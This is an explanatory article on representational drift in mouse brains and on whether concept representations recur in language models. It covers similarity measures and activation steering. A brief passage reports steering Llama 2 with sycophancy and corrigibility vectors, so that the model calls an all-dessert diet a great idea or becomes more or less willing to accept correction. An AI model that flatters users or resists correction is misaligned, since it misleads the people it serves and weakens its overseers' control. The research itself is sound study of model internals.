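# Whether neural representations are stable and recur across occasions in brains and artificial networks

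## What would it mean for a representation to come back?

Neuroscientists and AI researchers use the word *representation* for a pattern of activity, in a brain or an artificial neural network, that carries information about a stimulus, a concept or an action. Much work in both fields assumes that these patterns recur. For example, the activity that accompanies the smell of an orange today should accompany it again next month. Long recordings from animals have cast doubt on this assumption for several brain regions. The doubt is more recent for large language models, the networks behind chatbots, where it matters in practice because some methods of monitoring and controlling these models depend on a concept having the same internal pattern from one use to the next.

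In *Representational drift in primary olfactory cortex*, Schoonover, Ohashi and colleagues (2020) followed the same cells in each of six mice for 32 days to record their responses to the same odours. They cemented a thin silicon probe to each mouse's skull, with its recording sites in the piriform cortex, the main cortical area for smell. Every eighth day, the mice received each odour from a small panel seven times, while awake and with no task to do. The cells' response to a given odour on the last day bore little resemblance to their response on the first.

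A language model consists of a procedure for calculation and a very large set of numbers, its *weights*, which determine how strongly each part of the network acts on the next. The weights stay the same unless someone trains the model further. Without further training, a model that receives the same sentence twice, a month apart, does the same calculation and produces the same internal activity, apart from small rounding differences that can arise in the hardware. The reply may still vary because chatbots usually pick each word partly at random, but this doesn't change the activity for the sentence itself.

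A mouse's brain does not stay fixed in this way. In their review *Representational drift*, Driscoll, Duncker and Harvey (2022) point out that the connections between neurons turn over at high rates in many brain areas. In the hippocampus, a region important for memory and navigation, the turnover can be complete within a month, though some connections in the cortex last much longer. Artificial networks are also easier to measure. According to the essay *Interpretability vs Neuroscience* (2021), someone who studies an artificial network can record every unit's response to as many inputs as they like, without noise, and can return later to the same units. A neuroscientist records a small sample of cells and soon loses access to them. Identical input therefore brings back identical activity in the model almost by definition, but experiments are needed to find out whether it does in the mouse.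 The main uncertainty about the model is what happens to a concept's activity when the surrounding words change.

### Neurons, units and activity vectors

A neuron is a cell that sends brief electrical pulses, called spikes, to other cells. The Transmitter's *The neural code at 100* (2026) recounts how the physiologist Edgar Douglas Adrian showed in two 1926 articles that neurons communicate through trains of spikes. A neuron's *tuning* is how its activity depends on some feature of the world. For example, one cell in the piriform cortex may fire strongly to one odour and hardly at all to another, and a "place cell" in the hippocampus fires when the animal is in a particular spot.

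Suppose a researcher records three neurons, and after one sniff they fire 12, 0 and 5 spikes. The list (12, 0, 5) is an *activity vector*. It marks a point in a space with three axes, one per neuron. With a hundred neurons, the space has a hundred axes. The researcher can then measure how alike two responses are by how close together their points lie, or by how close in direction the arrows from the origin to those points are.

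An artificial unit is simpler than a neuron. It holds a number computed from the numbers in other units and the weights between them. Units form layers, each of which works on the output of the layer before. Most current language models are *transformers*. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a starting vector that often has thousands of entries. Each layer computes an update from the current vectors and adds it to them (*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering*, 2023). One part of the layer, called attention, brings in information from earlier tokens, and a second part processes the vector at each position separately. The running total is the *residual stream*. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a prediction of the next token. We write *h* for the residual-stream vector at one token and one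 layer.

Older systems such as Word2Vec gave each word the same vector in every sentence. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026) gives examples of the meaning this misses, such as "bad" not being negative in "Not too bad actually" and "bank" having several unrelated meanings. A transformer also starts with the same stored vector each time a word appears, but its layers then change that vector depending on the text before the word.

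### Four senses of "again"

People who ask whether a representation comes back may be asking any of four questions, and evidence on one can be nearly useless for answering another.

The narrowest question is whether the same input to a system in the same state produces the same activity. For a brain, the best approximation is to repeat a stimulus within one session. The responses still differ a little between presentations (*trial-to-trial variability*), but these differences do not build up over time. A model with fixed weights produces the same activity each time it receives the same text. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) proved in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* that, for standard transformers, two different prompts almost surely produce different vectors at the last token.

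The proof starts from the squared distance between the final vectors of two fixed prompts, which is a smooth function of the model's weights in a strong sense (real-analytic). Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so small that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of falling in it. It is not zero everywhere, because for any two prompts one can construct weights that give them different vectors, and ordinary training never moves the weights into the small set. In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts had the same final vector. The theorem rules out exact equality but does not establish how far apart two vectors will be. Since a concept's vector will never be exactly the same in a new sentence, *recurrence* has to mean the return of a pattern close to the earlier one.

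A concept's representation can shift when the concept appears in another context. In *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry*, Hu, Niu and Varma (2026) placed about a thousand words in a neutral sentence ("Thinking of the following concept: ...") and then in sentences that stressed, for instance, the feelings each word evokes. They measured each word's shift by subtracting its vector in the neutral sentence from its vector in the new one. Context did not shift all words the same way, so subtracting one common shift would not correct for it. The single most important direction accounted for only about 7 to 15 percent of the variance in the shifts. Since the network's weights had not changed, this is *context dependence*, which brains also show.

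A third question is whether a representation comes back in the same system after learning, or after time has passed. Time alone does not change a model, so for a model the question arises only when somebody changes the weights. In an animal, the effects of learning and time are hard to separate, because its brain keeps changing its connections and the excitability of its cells (*plasticity*) whether or not an experimenter is teaching it anything. *Representational drift* is change in the activity for a given stimulus or task that accumulates over time while behaviour stays the same. Schoonover and colleagues cite earlier work on primary sensory areas in which responses varied from day to day within fixed bounds. This variation is not drift, because it does not accumulate.

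In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) found that answers represented as factual in a model's activity at the start of a conversation could be represented as non-factual by the end. This counts as a change in context rather than a change over time, because the model's weights stayed fixed while the text it was processing grew.

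Finally, one can ask whether a pattern recurs in another individual, or in a separately trained network. The activity vectors cannot be compared directly, because their axes do not match. The twelfth neuron in one mouse's recording has no counterpart in the next mouse, and two language models may have vectors of different lengths. (Copies of one model do share axes, so researchers at different institutions can all study the same car-detecting unit in the image network InceptionV1.) The *representational geometry*, the pattern of distances or similarities among the activity vectors for different stimuli, can still recur across individuals. Eppler, Kaschube and Rumpel (2025), in *Statistical learning and representational drift*, illustrate the idea with a circle of points drawn on a chess pawn. Turning the pawn changes every point's coordinates but not the distances between the points. Hu and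 colleagues found this kind of agreement across language models. They used knowledge of which words shifted alike in one model to predict shifts in another better than chance, although the two models share no axes.

### Activation steering and what it takes for granted

The practical stake in these distinctions is clearest in *activation steering*, a technique for changing a model's behaviour by altering its internal activity while it runs, with no change to the weights. The usual recipe begins with two sets of prompts, one in which some concept or behaviour is present and one in which it is absent. Researchers run the model on both sets, record *h* at a chosen layer, and subtract one mean from the other:

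v = mean of h with the concept − mean of h without it

The result, v, is the *steering vector*. In later runs they add it to the residual stream at that layer with some strength a:

h → h + a v

A positive a pushes the model towards the concept, a negative a pushes it away, and a larger value pushes harder.

*Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* used a single pair of opposed prompts, such as love and hate. Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, averaged the differences over hundreds of pairs. The prompts in each pair contained the same multiple-choice question and differed only in the answer letter at the end, so the subtraction cancelled most of what they shared. One of their vectors was for sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. The researchers asked Llama 2 about eating only dessert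 at every meal. Its answer called this a great idea when they added the vector with strength 2, and warned about sugar and fat when they added it with strength −2.

The measured effects were less even than this example suggests. In the 13-billion-parameter version of the model, adding the vector for corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or modification) raised the average probability of the matching answer from 0.57 to 0.83, and subtracting it lowered the probability to 0.45. Adding the sycophancy vector had little effect on the same kind of test, changing the probability from 0.63 to 0.60. The method is still standard. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) use the difference of means as their main protocol in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, though they say nobody knows precisely why steering works.

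Researchers compute v on one set of prompts and then use it on others, which assumes that the direction means the same thing each time. For that to hold, the direction must still track the concept in the new text, and a push along it must still have the same effect on later layers. Either condition can fail without the other. Hu and colleagues regard single-vector steering as a useful approximation that discards the part of a concept's movement specific to that concept. *Representations in Motion* (2026) notes that researchers typically extract such directions at one fixed layer, and that the directions do not always carry over to new phrasings. Braun, who worked with 36 sets of questions about a model's behaviour and personality, found that different styles of training prompt gave vectors that pointed in different directions for the same behaviour but worked about equally well. This counts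 against the view that each behaviour has a single direction. In Lampinen and colleagues' experiments, steering along one direction had very different effects at different points in a conversation.

Adding v creates a new pattern that shares a component with old ones, so strictly speaking, steering doesn't bring an earlier pattern back either. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) builds on the theorem of Nikolaou and colleagues to show that almost surely no real prompt can produce a steered state. Experiments have to determine whether the later layers process a steered state as they would a natural pattern.

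Steering within one frozen model therefore assumes that a representation recurs across contexts. If the model were trained further, it would also matter whether the representation had changed. Using v in a different model, or in a brain, would require some match between individuals' representations as well.

### Why neuroscientists expected stability, and the quarrel over words

Neuroscience long made a similar assumption. On the traditional view, as the Simons Foundation (2023) summarises it, learning forms pathways between neurons, and using the knowledge later means using those pathways again. Researchers had a more specific reason to expect stability in smell. Each odour activates its own scattered group of cells in the piriform cortex, so researchers thought the group determined the odour's identity and therefore should not change. In the olfactory bulb, which sends signals to the piriform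 cortex, each odour evokes a pattern that stays stable for months, so the input seemed dependable too.

Before two-photon imaging, a microscope technique that lets researchers find the same cells again weeks later, hardly anyone could check whether a representation stayed the same. Eppler recalls in an interview with the Centre de Recerca Matemàtica, *What memory has to balance*, that "you only had snapshots". An animal's behaviour seemed constant when no one was training it, so people inferred that its brain was constant too.

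When several teams reported shifting responses in the 2000s, many colleagues blamed the equipment. An electrode that slips by a few thousandths of a millimetre may start recording a neighbouring cell, which looks the same in the data as the first cell changing its tuning. The Transmitter's *What ‘drifting representations’ reveal about the brain* describes a meeting of roughly 100 neuroscientists at the Janelia Research Campus in Virginia in April 2023. The organisers had attendees vote on competing explanations on whiteboards. Five attributed drift largely to measurement artefact, low statistical power or poor analysis, but by the end of the meeting no one firmly held that view. People who travel to a four-day meeting on drift are hardly neutral, but the change of mind followed better recordings.

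Researchers agree that something changes, but not on what to call it. Driscoll and colleagues use the term "representational drift" but question both words. "Representation" suggests an internal map of the outside world, whereas much brain activity may exist to get something done. An animal that has learned to turn right at a signal needs brain activity that ends in a right turn, but its brain need not hold a picture of the signal at any point. "Drift" has a technical meaning in physics, where it contrasts with diffusion, and nobody has yet characterised the changes well enough to say which they resemble. *Wider Than the Sky* raises a related difficulty about smell. The piriform cortex lacks the orderly layout found in the brain areas for vision and hearing, so it may have no map that could shift.

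David Leopold of the US National Institute of Mental Health, who attended the Janelia meeting, told The Transmitter that the phrase attracts people who study "fundamentally different systems and different processes" and who then talk past each other. He also doubts that researchers should ever have expected responses to stay the same, since the brain's job is to adapt.

Defining a representation as just activity that carries information about something answers most of Driscoll and colleagues' worry. The activity before a right turn then counts as a representation, whatever the rest of the brain does with it. Leopold's objection still applies, because "drift", defined just as minimally, only describes an observation. The changes it covers in a mouse's hippocampus and in a monkey's visual cortex may have nothing else in common.

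Eppler and colleagues instead use "activity pattern" for what the cells do at a given time and "representational similarity" for the relations among patterns, and they tie a stable percept to those relations. The tuning of every cell in a recording could then drift while the relations that matter for perception stay the same. Two laboratories using different definitions could look at the same data and disagree about whether the representation had changed.

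## How do researchers test whether a pattern has recurred?

Two laboratories that share a definition can still disagree about the same data, because different measures of sameness respond to different kinds of change. An example with two imaginary neurons and two stimuli, A and B, shows this. The numbers give each neuron's activity relative to its usual level, so a negative number means activity below that level.

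| | Stimulus A | Stimulus B |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| Day 30 | (0, 1) | (−1, 0) |

### Tuning, angles and old decoders

The simplest comparison takes one neuron at a time. A researcher lists the neuron's responses to all the stimuli on day 1 (x), does the same on day n (y), and computes the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)(yᵢ − ȳ) / √( Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² · Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)² )

Here x̄ and ȳ are the neuron's mean responses on the two days. A value of 1 means that the neuron prefers the same stimuli as before, in the same proportions. A value near 0 means that the old tuning does not predict the new one, and −1 means a complete reversal. The formula removes the mean and the scale, so a neuron that now fires twice as much to everything still scores 1. In the example, neuron 1 responds more to A than to B by one unit on both days and scores 1, although its activity has dropped for both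 stimuli. Neuron 2 has swapped its preference and scores −1. (With only two stimuli, no other values are possible, so real experiments need more.)

Some experiments track a particular feature of the tuning instead. Driscoll, Pettit and colleagues (2017), in *Dynamic reorganization of neuronal activity patterns in parietal cortex*, had mice run through a virtual T-shaped maze for weeks. They counted how many cells with a clear peak of activity at one place in the maze still had a peak within 70 centimetres of that place on a later day. Counts like this show whether cells stop responding or respond at a different place, which a single number for the whole population can't show.

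The next measure compares whole activity vectors. If u is the response to a stimulus on day 1 and v the response to the same stimulus on day n, the angle θ between them follows from

cos θ = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

The numerator multiplies the two vectors neuron by neuron and sums the products, and |u| and |v| are the vectors' lengths. An angle of 0 degrees means the pattern is the same, though it may be stronger or weaker overall, and 90 degrees means no overlap. Many papers report the Pearson correlation across neurons, which is the cosine computed after subtracting each vector's mean. For stimulus A in the example, u · v = 1×0 + 0×1 = 0, so the angle is 90 degrees. The angle for B is also 90 degrees, so neither pattern has recurred by this measure.

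The measured similarity also depends on what the vector contains. In *Continual-learning rules shape representational drift*, Si and Qin (2026) trained an artificial network on 18 tasks in turn and repeatedly measured its internal activity on the first task. The correlation between the first and last measurements was about 0.63 when the vectors contained each unit's average activity, but about 0.43 when they contained the units' time courses within a trial.

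A decoder offers a more practical test. On day 1, the researcher fits weights w and an offset b so that the score

s = w · h + b

is positive when the activity vector h comes from stimulus A and negative when it comes from B. The researcher then applies the same w and b on day n. In the example, a good day-1 decoder is "first neuron minus second", which gives +1 for A and −1 for B. On day 30, it gives −1 for both, so it labels everything B and is right half the time, as a coin toss would be. The information is still there, however. A new decoder that adds the two neurons separates the day-30 responses perfectly. For this reason, researchers usually train a fresh decoder each day alongside the old one.

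An old decoder can also fail because of how the researcher fitted it. Haimerl and Machens (2025), in *Representational drift without synaptic plasticity*, simulated a network in which only the cells' excitability changed from day to day. Decoders fitted to one day did poorly on others, but a decoder trained across many days performed close to the best possible. Schoonover and colleagues had made a similar comparison using real odour responses in mice. They trained one decoder on a mixture of trials from four earlier days and another on the same number of trials from day 24 alone, then tested both on day 32. With eight odours to choose from, the mixed decoder was right 26 percent of the time and the single-day decoder 30 percent. This counts against a group of stable, informative cells that a decoder could easily find, although four days and 23 cells per mouse provide little data for finding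 one.

### Comparing relations, and fitting a map

The remaining measures don't require the vectors themselves to return. In *representational similarity analysis*, the researcher computes the distance between the responses to every pair of stimuli on day 1, does the same on day n, and compares the two lists of distances. Raju (2026), in *Geometric Reliability of Neural Population Codes*, uses

S = ρ(D₁, D₂)

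where D₁ and D₂ are the lists and ρ is the Spearman correlation, which compares rank orders. If S is 1, the pairs of stimuli that were most alike before are still the most alike, and so on down the list. The example has only one pair. The distance between A and B is √2 on both days, so the geometry has not changed at all.

*Centred kernel alignment*, or CKA, is the version most common in AI research. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it for comparing artificial networks. Let X be a table of day-1 activity with one row per stimulus and one column per unit, after subtracting each column's mean, and let Y be the same for day n. Then

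CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / ( ‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖ )

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The numerator is large when pairs of stimuli that are similar in X are also similar in Y, and the denominator scales the result so that a perfect match scores 1. Rotating all the activity vectors together, or making them all larger by the same factor, leaves the score the same. The columns of X and Y need not be the same neurons, or even equal in number. The example scores 1, as any two-stimulus comparison would.

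CKA can err in both directions on brain data. When an experiment has few stimuli and many neurons, the plain formula gives high scores even to tables of random numbers, as Murphy and Zylberberg (2024) showed in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*. Shuffling real recordings barely lowered the score. The usual correction for the number of stimuli leaves an opposite error, which Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025) worked out in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*. If the two recordings sample different neurons, the expected score is roughly the true value multiplied by

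1 / √( (1 + (γ₁ − 1)/Q₁) (1 + (γ₂ − 1)/Q₂) )

where Q is the number of neurons recorded and γ is the effective number of dimensions that the activity occupies. Two samples of 200 neurons from populations with identical 300-dimensional representations would score about 0.40. A researcher who didn't know this could take the result for substantial change. The same paper offers an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling.

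The last approach is to fit an alignment map and compare the activity after applying it. With X and Y as before, but the same number of columns in each, the *orthogonal Procrustes* method looks for the rotation or reflection Q that minimises

‖XQ − Y‖

and treats what remains as the difference between the two days. In the example, a quarter turn carries both day-1 vectors exactly onto their day-30 versions, so nothing remains.

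More flexible maps between two sets of responses find more agreement, some of it spurious. Kornblith and colleagues proved that a measure unaffected by arbitrary invertible linear maps becomes useless once there are at least as many units as stimuli, because it then gives every full-rank representation the same score. With a hundred neurons and eight odours, a linear map can typically turn the day-1 responses into any day-30 responses. A fair test therefore fits the map on some stimuli and checks it on others. Alignment can also remove the change a researcher wants to study. Many methods for decoding brain activity over months align each day's recording with the others. Lyu, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *NeuroLens* that stable decoding does not show whether such a method has preserved changes due to learning.

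### Which measure answers which question?

In the example, the angles and the old decoder indicate that the patterns are gone, while the distances and the alignment map indicate that nothing important has changed. Both results correctly describe a rotation. The survey *Similarity of Neural Network Models* by Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023) gives a rule for choosing between them. A measure should be unaffected by exactly those transformations that the researcher considers irrelevant. Rotation is irrelevant if the question is whether two odours are still as alike as they were, but it matters when individual axes or directions have a fixed meaning.

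Activation steering depends on such directions. In the example, the day-1 steering vector from B to A is (1, 0) − (0, 1) = (1, −1). On day 30, it is (0, 1) − (−1, 0) = (1, 1), which is perpendicular to the old one. Adding the old vector would no longer push the activity from B towards A, even though the geometry is intact. Anyone who wants to reuse a direction without refitting it should therefore check the angle between the old and new directions and whether old decoders still work. High geometry scores mean only that a map between the two days might make the old direction usable again.

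In real data, too, response vectors can change while their geometry stays similar. *Representational drift under spontaneous activity* (2025) reports that mean responses to the same stimulus correlated at only about 0.4 across sessions, while the angles between the differences in responses to different stimuli stayed within a narrow range. In the piriform recordings, however, both the vectors and the geometry changed.

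All these measures have a further limit, because activity can change while the system as a whole behaves exactly as before. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025) worked this out in *Not all solutions are created equal* for a network with one hidden layer and no nonlinear steps. Its hidden activity is h = W₁x and its output is W₂h, where x is the input and W₁ and W₂ are tables of weights. For any invertible matrix Q, replacing W₁ with QW₁ and W₂ with W₂Q⁻¹ changes the hidden activity to Qh but leaves the output the same for every input, because the two changes cancel. The geometry of the hidden activity survives if Q is a rotation, but changes if Q stretches some directions more than others. Braun and colleagues used this kind of freedom to make the hidden responses to a set of items form the shape of an elephant while the network still performed its task perfectly. When they let the weights drift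 among equivalent solutions, a decoder trained on the original hidden activity soon failed.

A failed decoder or a changed similarity matrix is therefore not evidence that the system works differently. Nor do unchanged results show that it works the same way, since a network can keep the same hidden activity while changing how later layers use it. Only an intervention can test whether shifting activity along a previously identified direction still has the same effect.

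### Separating change from noise

Because of trial-to-trial variability, a low similarity between days means little without a baseline. The usual one comes from splitting a day's trials into odd and even ones, averaging each half, and comparing the halves. Schoonover and colleagues used it to define a rate of drift:

drift rate = (angle across days − angle within days) / days elapsed

Suppose that the odd and even halves differ by 50 degrees, and that responses eight days apart differ by 60. Most of the 60 degrees is trial-to-trial variability. Subtracting the 50 leaves 10 degrees of drift over eight days, or 1.25 degrees per day, which is close to the average of 1.3 in the piriform recordings. This correction is rough, because the angles of independent changes do not add in a space with many axes. For correlations, researchers can use the agreement between halves to estimate how much noise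 has lowered the correlation, as *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) does for the signals behind decisions. This works if the noise in the two halves is independent.

The baseline similarity within a single session can be very low. Raju analysed 39 recording sessions from ten mice, using random samples of ten neurons and two repetitions of each stimulus in each half of a session. The distance matrices from the two halves correlated at only 0.04 on average. With so little data, a comparison between days would show almost no similarity whether or not the brain had changed.

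Odd and even trials alternate, so anything that changes slowly over the session affects both halves alike. When Raju divided the same trials into early and late halves, the matrices agreed less. The gap was only 0.027, but that was two-thirds of the average agreement. In the 2017 maze experiment, shifts were also slightly larger between the first and second halves of a session than between odd and even trials. Some of the change that researchers using an odd-even baseline attribute to the days between sessions may therefore build up within an hour. Comparing early with late trials would make a stricter baseline.

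Researchers also need to know how much similarity to expect if none of the original pattern has survived. This baseline is often above zero because firing rates cannot be negative. For example, the vectors (3, 1, 2) and (1, 2, 3) rank the neurons differently, yet their cosine similarity is 0.79. Driscoll and colleagues estimated the chance level by shuffling the cells' identities separately on each day and repeating the analysis, which shows the result expected if the cells had exchanged roles at random. For comparisons of geometry, Schoonover and colleagues shuffled the stimulus labels instead.

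The final check separates drift from day-to-day scatter. The researcher averages the similarity over all pairs of sessions that are the same interval apart and plots this average against the interval. With T equally spaced sessions, and s(i, j) for the similarity between sessions i and j, the average at a gap of d sessions is

S(d) = [ s(1, 1+d) + s(2, 2+d) + … + s(T−d, T) ] / (T − d)

If the similarity between responses is 0.9 within a day, falls to 0.6 after one week and is still 0.6 after four, the responses are scattering around a fixed average, perhaps because the animal is more alert on some days than on others. If the similarity instead keeps falling, to 0.6, then 0.4, then 0.2, the change is accumulating. Schoonover and colleagues argued from such a decline that uneven odour delivery and fluctuating arousal could not explain their results. Their argument doesn't rule out causes that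 themselves build up, such as a gradual change in the animal's behaviour, or the experimenter losing a few neurons each week and unknowingly recording others in their place.

### Following the same neurons for weeks

Researchers use two-photon calcium imaging to track individual neurons in microscope images. The animal's neurons carry a protein that glows more brightly when the cell fires and calcium enters it. A microscope records the glow through a window in the skull. In the maze experiment, software searched each day's film separately for groups of pixels that brightened and dimmed together, and treated each group as a possible cell. It then matched cells across days by their position and their neighbours. The researchers checked the images of each cell by eye and kept only the days when they were confident of the match.

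If the software matches a cell to its neighbour, two perfectly stable cells will seem to have changed their tuning. The method can also make the population look more stable than it is, because the software only detects active cells. A cell that falls silent goes missing from the data instead of being counted as one that lost its response.

Silicon probes record the electrical spikes directly, with much better timing, but the experimenter cannot see the cells. Software sorts the spikes into presumed neurons by the shape of each spike as it appears at several recording sites. If the probe moves relative to the tissue, the shapes change, and the software may lose a cell or confuse it with another. A cemented probe moves less than one on an adjustable drive, but Schoonover and colleagues still looked for signs of failure:

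- A cell's average spike shape on the first day correlated with its shape on day 32 at a median of 0.97. Different cells recorded on the same day correlated at 0.31.
- The cells' estimated positions moved by a median of 3.5 micrometres, while the most similar other cell was typically 7.4 micrometres away.
- The timing pattern of each cell's spikes (how soon it tends to fire again after firing once) was also stable. The sorting software made no use of this pattern, so it served as an independent check.

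The position check cannot rule out mistaken identity for every cell, because a quarter of the cells moved by more than 5.6 micrometres and a quarter had a similar neighbour within 4.5 micrometres. Comparing odours within one session gives a stronger argument that the changes in response were not just tracking errors. Responses to odours that the mice smelled every day changed less than half as fast as responses to unfamiliar odours, in the same cells and on the same days. Losing track of cells should have affected both sets of responses equally.

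Both methods also select the cells that are easiest to follow. The piriform study tracked 379 cells for the full 32 days, or about 63 per mouse, compared with about 105 in a single session. Rule, O'Leary and Harvey (2019) explain in *Causes and consequences of representational drift* that even a perfectly tracked sample may misrepresent the whole population. Suppose the brain uses the sum of two neurons' activity, and their activity changes from (6, 4) to (3, 7). The sum is still 10, but an experimenter who records only the first neuron sees its response halve.

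Comparisons of geometry avoid part of the tracking problem because they don't need the same cells each day. In the piriform data, the geometry also changed, which supports the finding of drift without relying on matching cells across days. Some human recordings have no single cells to match. Lyu and colleagues used data from electrode grids in people who had lost the ability to speak clearly, and each channel picked up a mixture of nearby neurons.

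### What carries over to artificial networks

Most of these precautions are unnecessary in an artificial network, because researchers can record every unit without noise. Si and Qin taught an image-recognition network 20 tasks in sequence and saved a copy, called a checkpoint, after each one. They then ran the same images from the first task, which they had kept out of training, through all 20 checkpoints. A checkpoint compared with itself scores exactly 1, so any score below 1 between two checkpoints reflects a real difference in activity.

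Si and Qin replaced batch normalisation, a step in many image networks, because it would have confounded their measurement of drift. Batch normalisation rescales activity using running averages collected during training. These averages depend on the images the network saw most recently, so they would have shifted the responses to old images. The replacement works on each image separately. Si and Qin also trained ten networks from different random starting weights for each condition, since a single network might have been unusual.

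The choice of measure matters as much for artificial networks as for brains. Si and Qin found that the similarities among images were much more stable than the individual activity vectors, so their networks look stable or unstable depending on which is measured. A layer can easily have more units than there are test inputs, and when it does, uncorrected CKA scores run high and linear maps can fit anything. To compare two separately trained networks, researchers must either compare their geometry or fit a map between them.

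A language model with fixed weights needs a different baseline, because repeating a sentence gives no variation to measure against. The researcher has to compare how far a concept's vector moves after a meaningful change of context with how far it moves after a trivial one, such as a paraphrase. The distance between the vectors of unrelated concepts can serve as the chance level.

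## Does the same stimulus evoke the same activity weeks later?

The same stimulus evokes the same activity weeks later in some brain areas, but in others little of the original pattern remains after a month. Early evidence of large changes came from a 2013 study of the hippocampus in four mice. The mice ran back and forth on a familiar 84-centimetre track in ten sessions over 45 days. Each carried a microscope weighing less than two grams, which filmed calcium signals from 515 to 1,040 cells in CA1, a part of the hippocampus with many place cells.

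About 31 percent of the cells were active in any one session, but only 2.8 percent were active in all ten. The set of place cells also changed. A cell that had a place field (a stretch of track where it reliably fires) in one session had about a 25 percent chance of having one five days later, and about a 15 percent chance after 30 days. Between 178 and 268 of the 2,960 cells had a place field on a given day, so if the place cells were picked at random each day, the chance would be roughly 6 to 9 percent. The overlap was therefore still above chance after a month.

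The cells that returned mostly kept their old locations. Their fields moved by a median of 3.5 centimetres, and a typical field was 24 centimetres wide. A decoder trained on one day could still locate the mouse 30 days later with a median error of no more than about 13 centimetres. The decoder used only cells that had place fields on both days, so it shows that the returning cells carried enough information to locate the mouse. But a brain area that receives input from all the original cells would also lose input from those that had dropped out. The calcium indicator also missed isolated spikes, so some cells that seemed silent may have been firing weakly. The experimenters thought this was unlikely to explain the turnover, partly because strongly active cells were no more likely to return than weakly active ones.

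*The representation of context in mouse hippocampus is preserved despite neural drift* reports that later experiments have found that most CA1 cells change their firing rates or field locations within days, though a minority can stay the same for months. By some measures, two maps of one environment recorded at different times differ as much as maps of two different environments. In *Single‐Field Evolution Rule Governs the Dynamics of Representational Drift*, Chen, Yao and colleagues (2025) followed CA1 for up to 56 days and saw thousands of place fields form, disappear or persist. Their mice were also getting better at the mazes, so learning may account for some of the change.

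CA1 and CA3, neighbouring parts of the hippocampus, change at different rates. Dong, Madar and Sheffield (2021), in *Distinct place cell dynamics in CA1 and CA3 encode experience*, imaged both while mice got to know new virtual environments. CA1 place fields appeared quickly but had rearranged by the next day, whereas CA3 fields appeared gradually and then changed less. Which region changes more can depend on the interval. The review *Do hippocampal pyramidal cells respond to nonspatial stimuli?* describes an experiment with eight ten-minute sessions in the same box over about two days. CA1 firing rates moved steadily away from those of the first session and CA3 rates moved less, but within a single session CA3 rates changed more than CA1 rates.

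CA1 activity does not change this much in every species. In fruit bats that repeatedly flew nearly the same paths, hippocampal activity on a given path stayed largely the same over weeks. The regularity of the flights may matter as much as the species. If a mouse runs a little differently each week, its place cells receive different input, which alone could change their activity. In 2025, experimenters tested this possibility in mice by controlling what the animals saw and smelled in virtual reality.

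### Parietal cortex during a practised task

The mice in the 2013 study only had to run along a track, so their performance may not have depended on the recorded cells. Driscoll and colleagues chose a task that depended on the area they recorded, the posterior parietal cortex, which helps link what an animal sees to what it does. Their five mice saw either white or black walls at the start of the virtual T-maze, ran through a stretch that looked the same on every trial, and then had to turn left or right according to the colour they had seen. When the researchers suppressed activity in this area in a separate group of mice, performance fell from about 85 percent correct to just above chance.

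On a typical day, 29.1 percent of the active neurons were informative about the trial type, meaning that a decoder using one neuron alone could tell white trials from black ones better than chance. Only about 2 percent of these neurons were informative on every day that the researchers could identify them. Over several weeks, the probability that an informative neuron was still informative fell toward chance.

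Only 4.7 percent of cells reversed their preference, going from firing significantly more on one trial type to firing significantly more on the other. Within a single day, 1.4 percent did so, and randomly swapping the cells' identities between days would have given 45 to 50 percent. Most of the changes were gains or losses of a preference. A reversal harms an old decoder more than a loss does, because the cell then contributes evidence for the wrong answer instead of merely contributing nothing useful. Driscoll and colleagues found that decoders trained on one day became less accurate over time but still performed above chance.

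The mice might have been running differently, which would change the activity of cells that respond to movement. To test this, the researchers fitted a model for each cell that predicted its activity from the mouse's running and position in the maze, the trial type and the rewards. If only the behaviour had changed, a model fitted on one day should have kept working on later days, but its predictions got worse. After about 20 days, a cell was more likely to have lost or switched its relationship to behaviour than to have kept it, and only about 7 percent of cells had a consistent relationship throughout. The model corrects only for the behaviour it includes, so an unmeasured change in posture, for example, could still account for some of the drift.

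Learning something new did not noticeably speed up the change in activity from day to day. Two of the mice learned two further wall patterns while continuing to perform the original task, and during this learning their activity changed slightly faster within sessions. With only two mice, the experiment could easily have missed a modest effect across days.

### Smell, where little remains after a month

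The largest measured loss comes from the piriform cortex. In their 2020 preprint, Schoonover and colleagues compared the size of each cell's response to each odour on different days. They reported R², the share of the variation in one set of responses that another set predicts:

| Interval | R² |
|---|---|
| Within a day | 0.94 |
| 8 days | 0.52 |
| 16 days | 0.31 |
| 24 days | 0.22 |
| 32 days | 0.08 |

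Only 2.8 percent of the cells kept stable responses to the whole panel of odours. But the fraction of cells that responded to an odour and the variability between trials on a given day hardly changed. A failing electrode or a general loss of responsiveness would probably have changed both.

The angles grew by an average of 1.3 degrees a day, but the growth slowed over time. An exponential fit levelled off at 89.4 degrees, or almost no overlap, and the gap to that level shrank by about 63 percent every 28.3 days. Averaged over the 32 days, the fitted curve gives 1.0 degree a day. Rates also varied widely between pairs of days, with a standard deviation of 1.2 degrees a day.

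Earlier work had suggested that the start of a response is enough to identify an odour, and this early activity might have been stable even if the rest of the response was not. Schoonover and colleagues therefore trained a decoder on only the first 200 milliseconds after the first sniff. Its accuracy in identifying which of four odours was presented fell from 74 percent on the first day to 33 percent on day 32, when guessing would be right 25 percent of the time.

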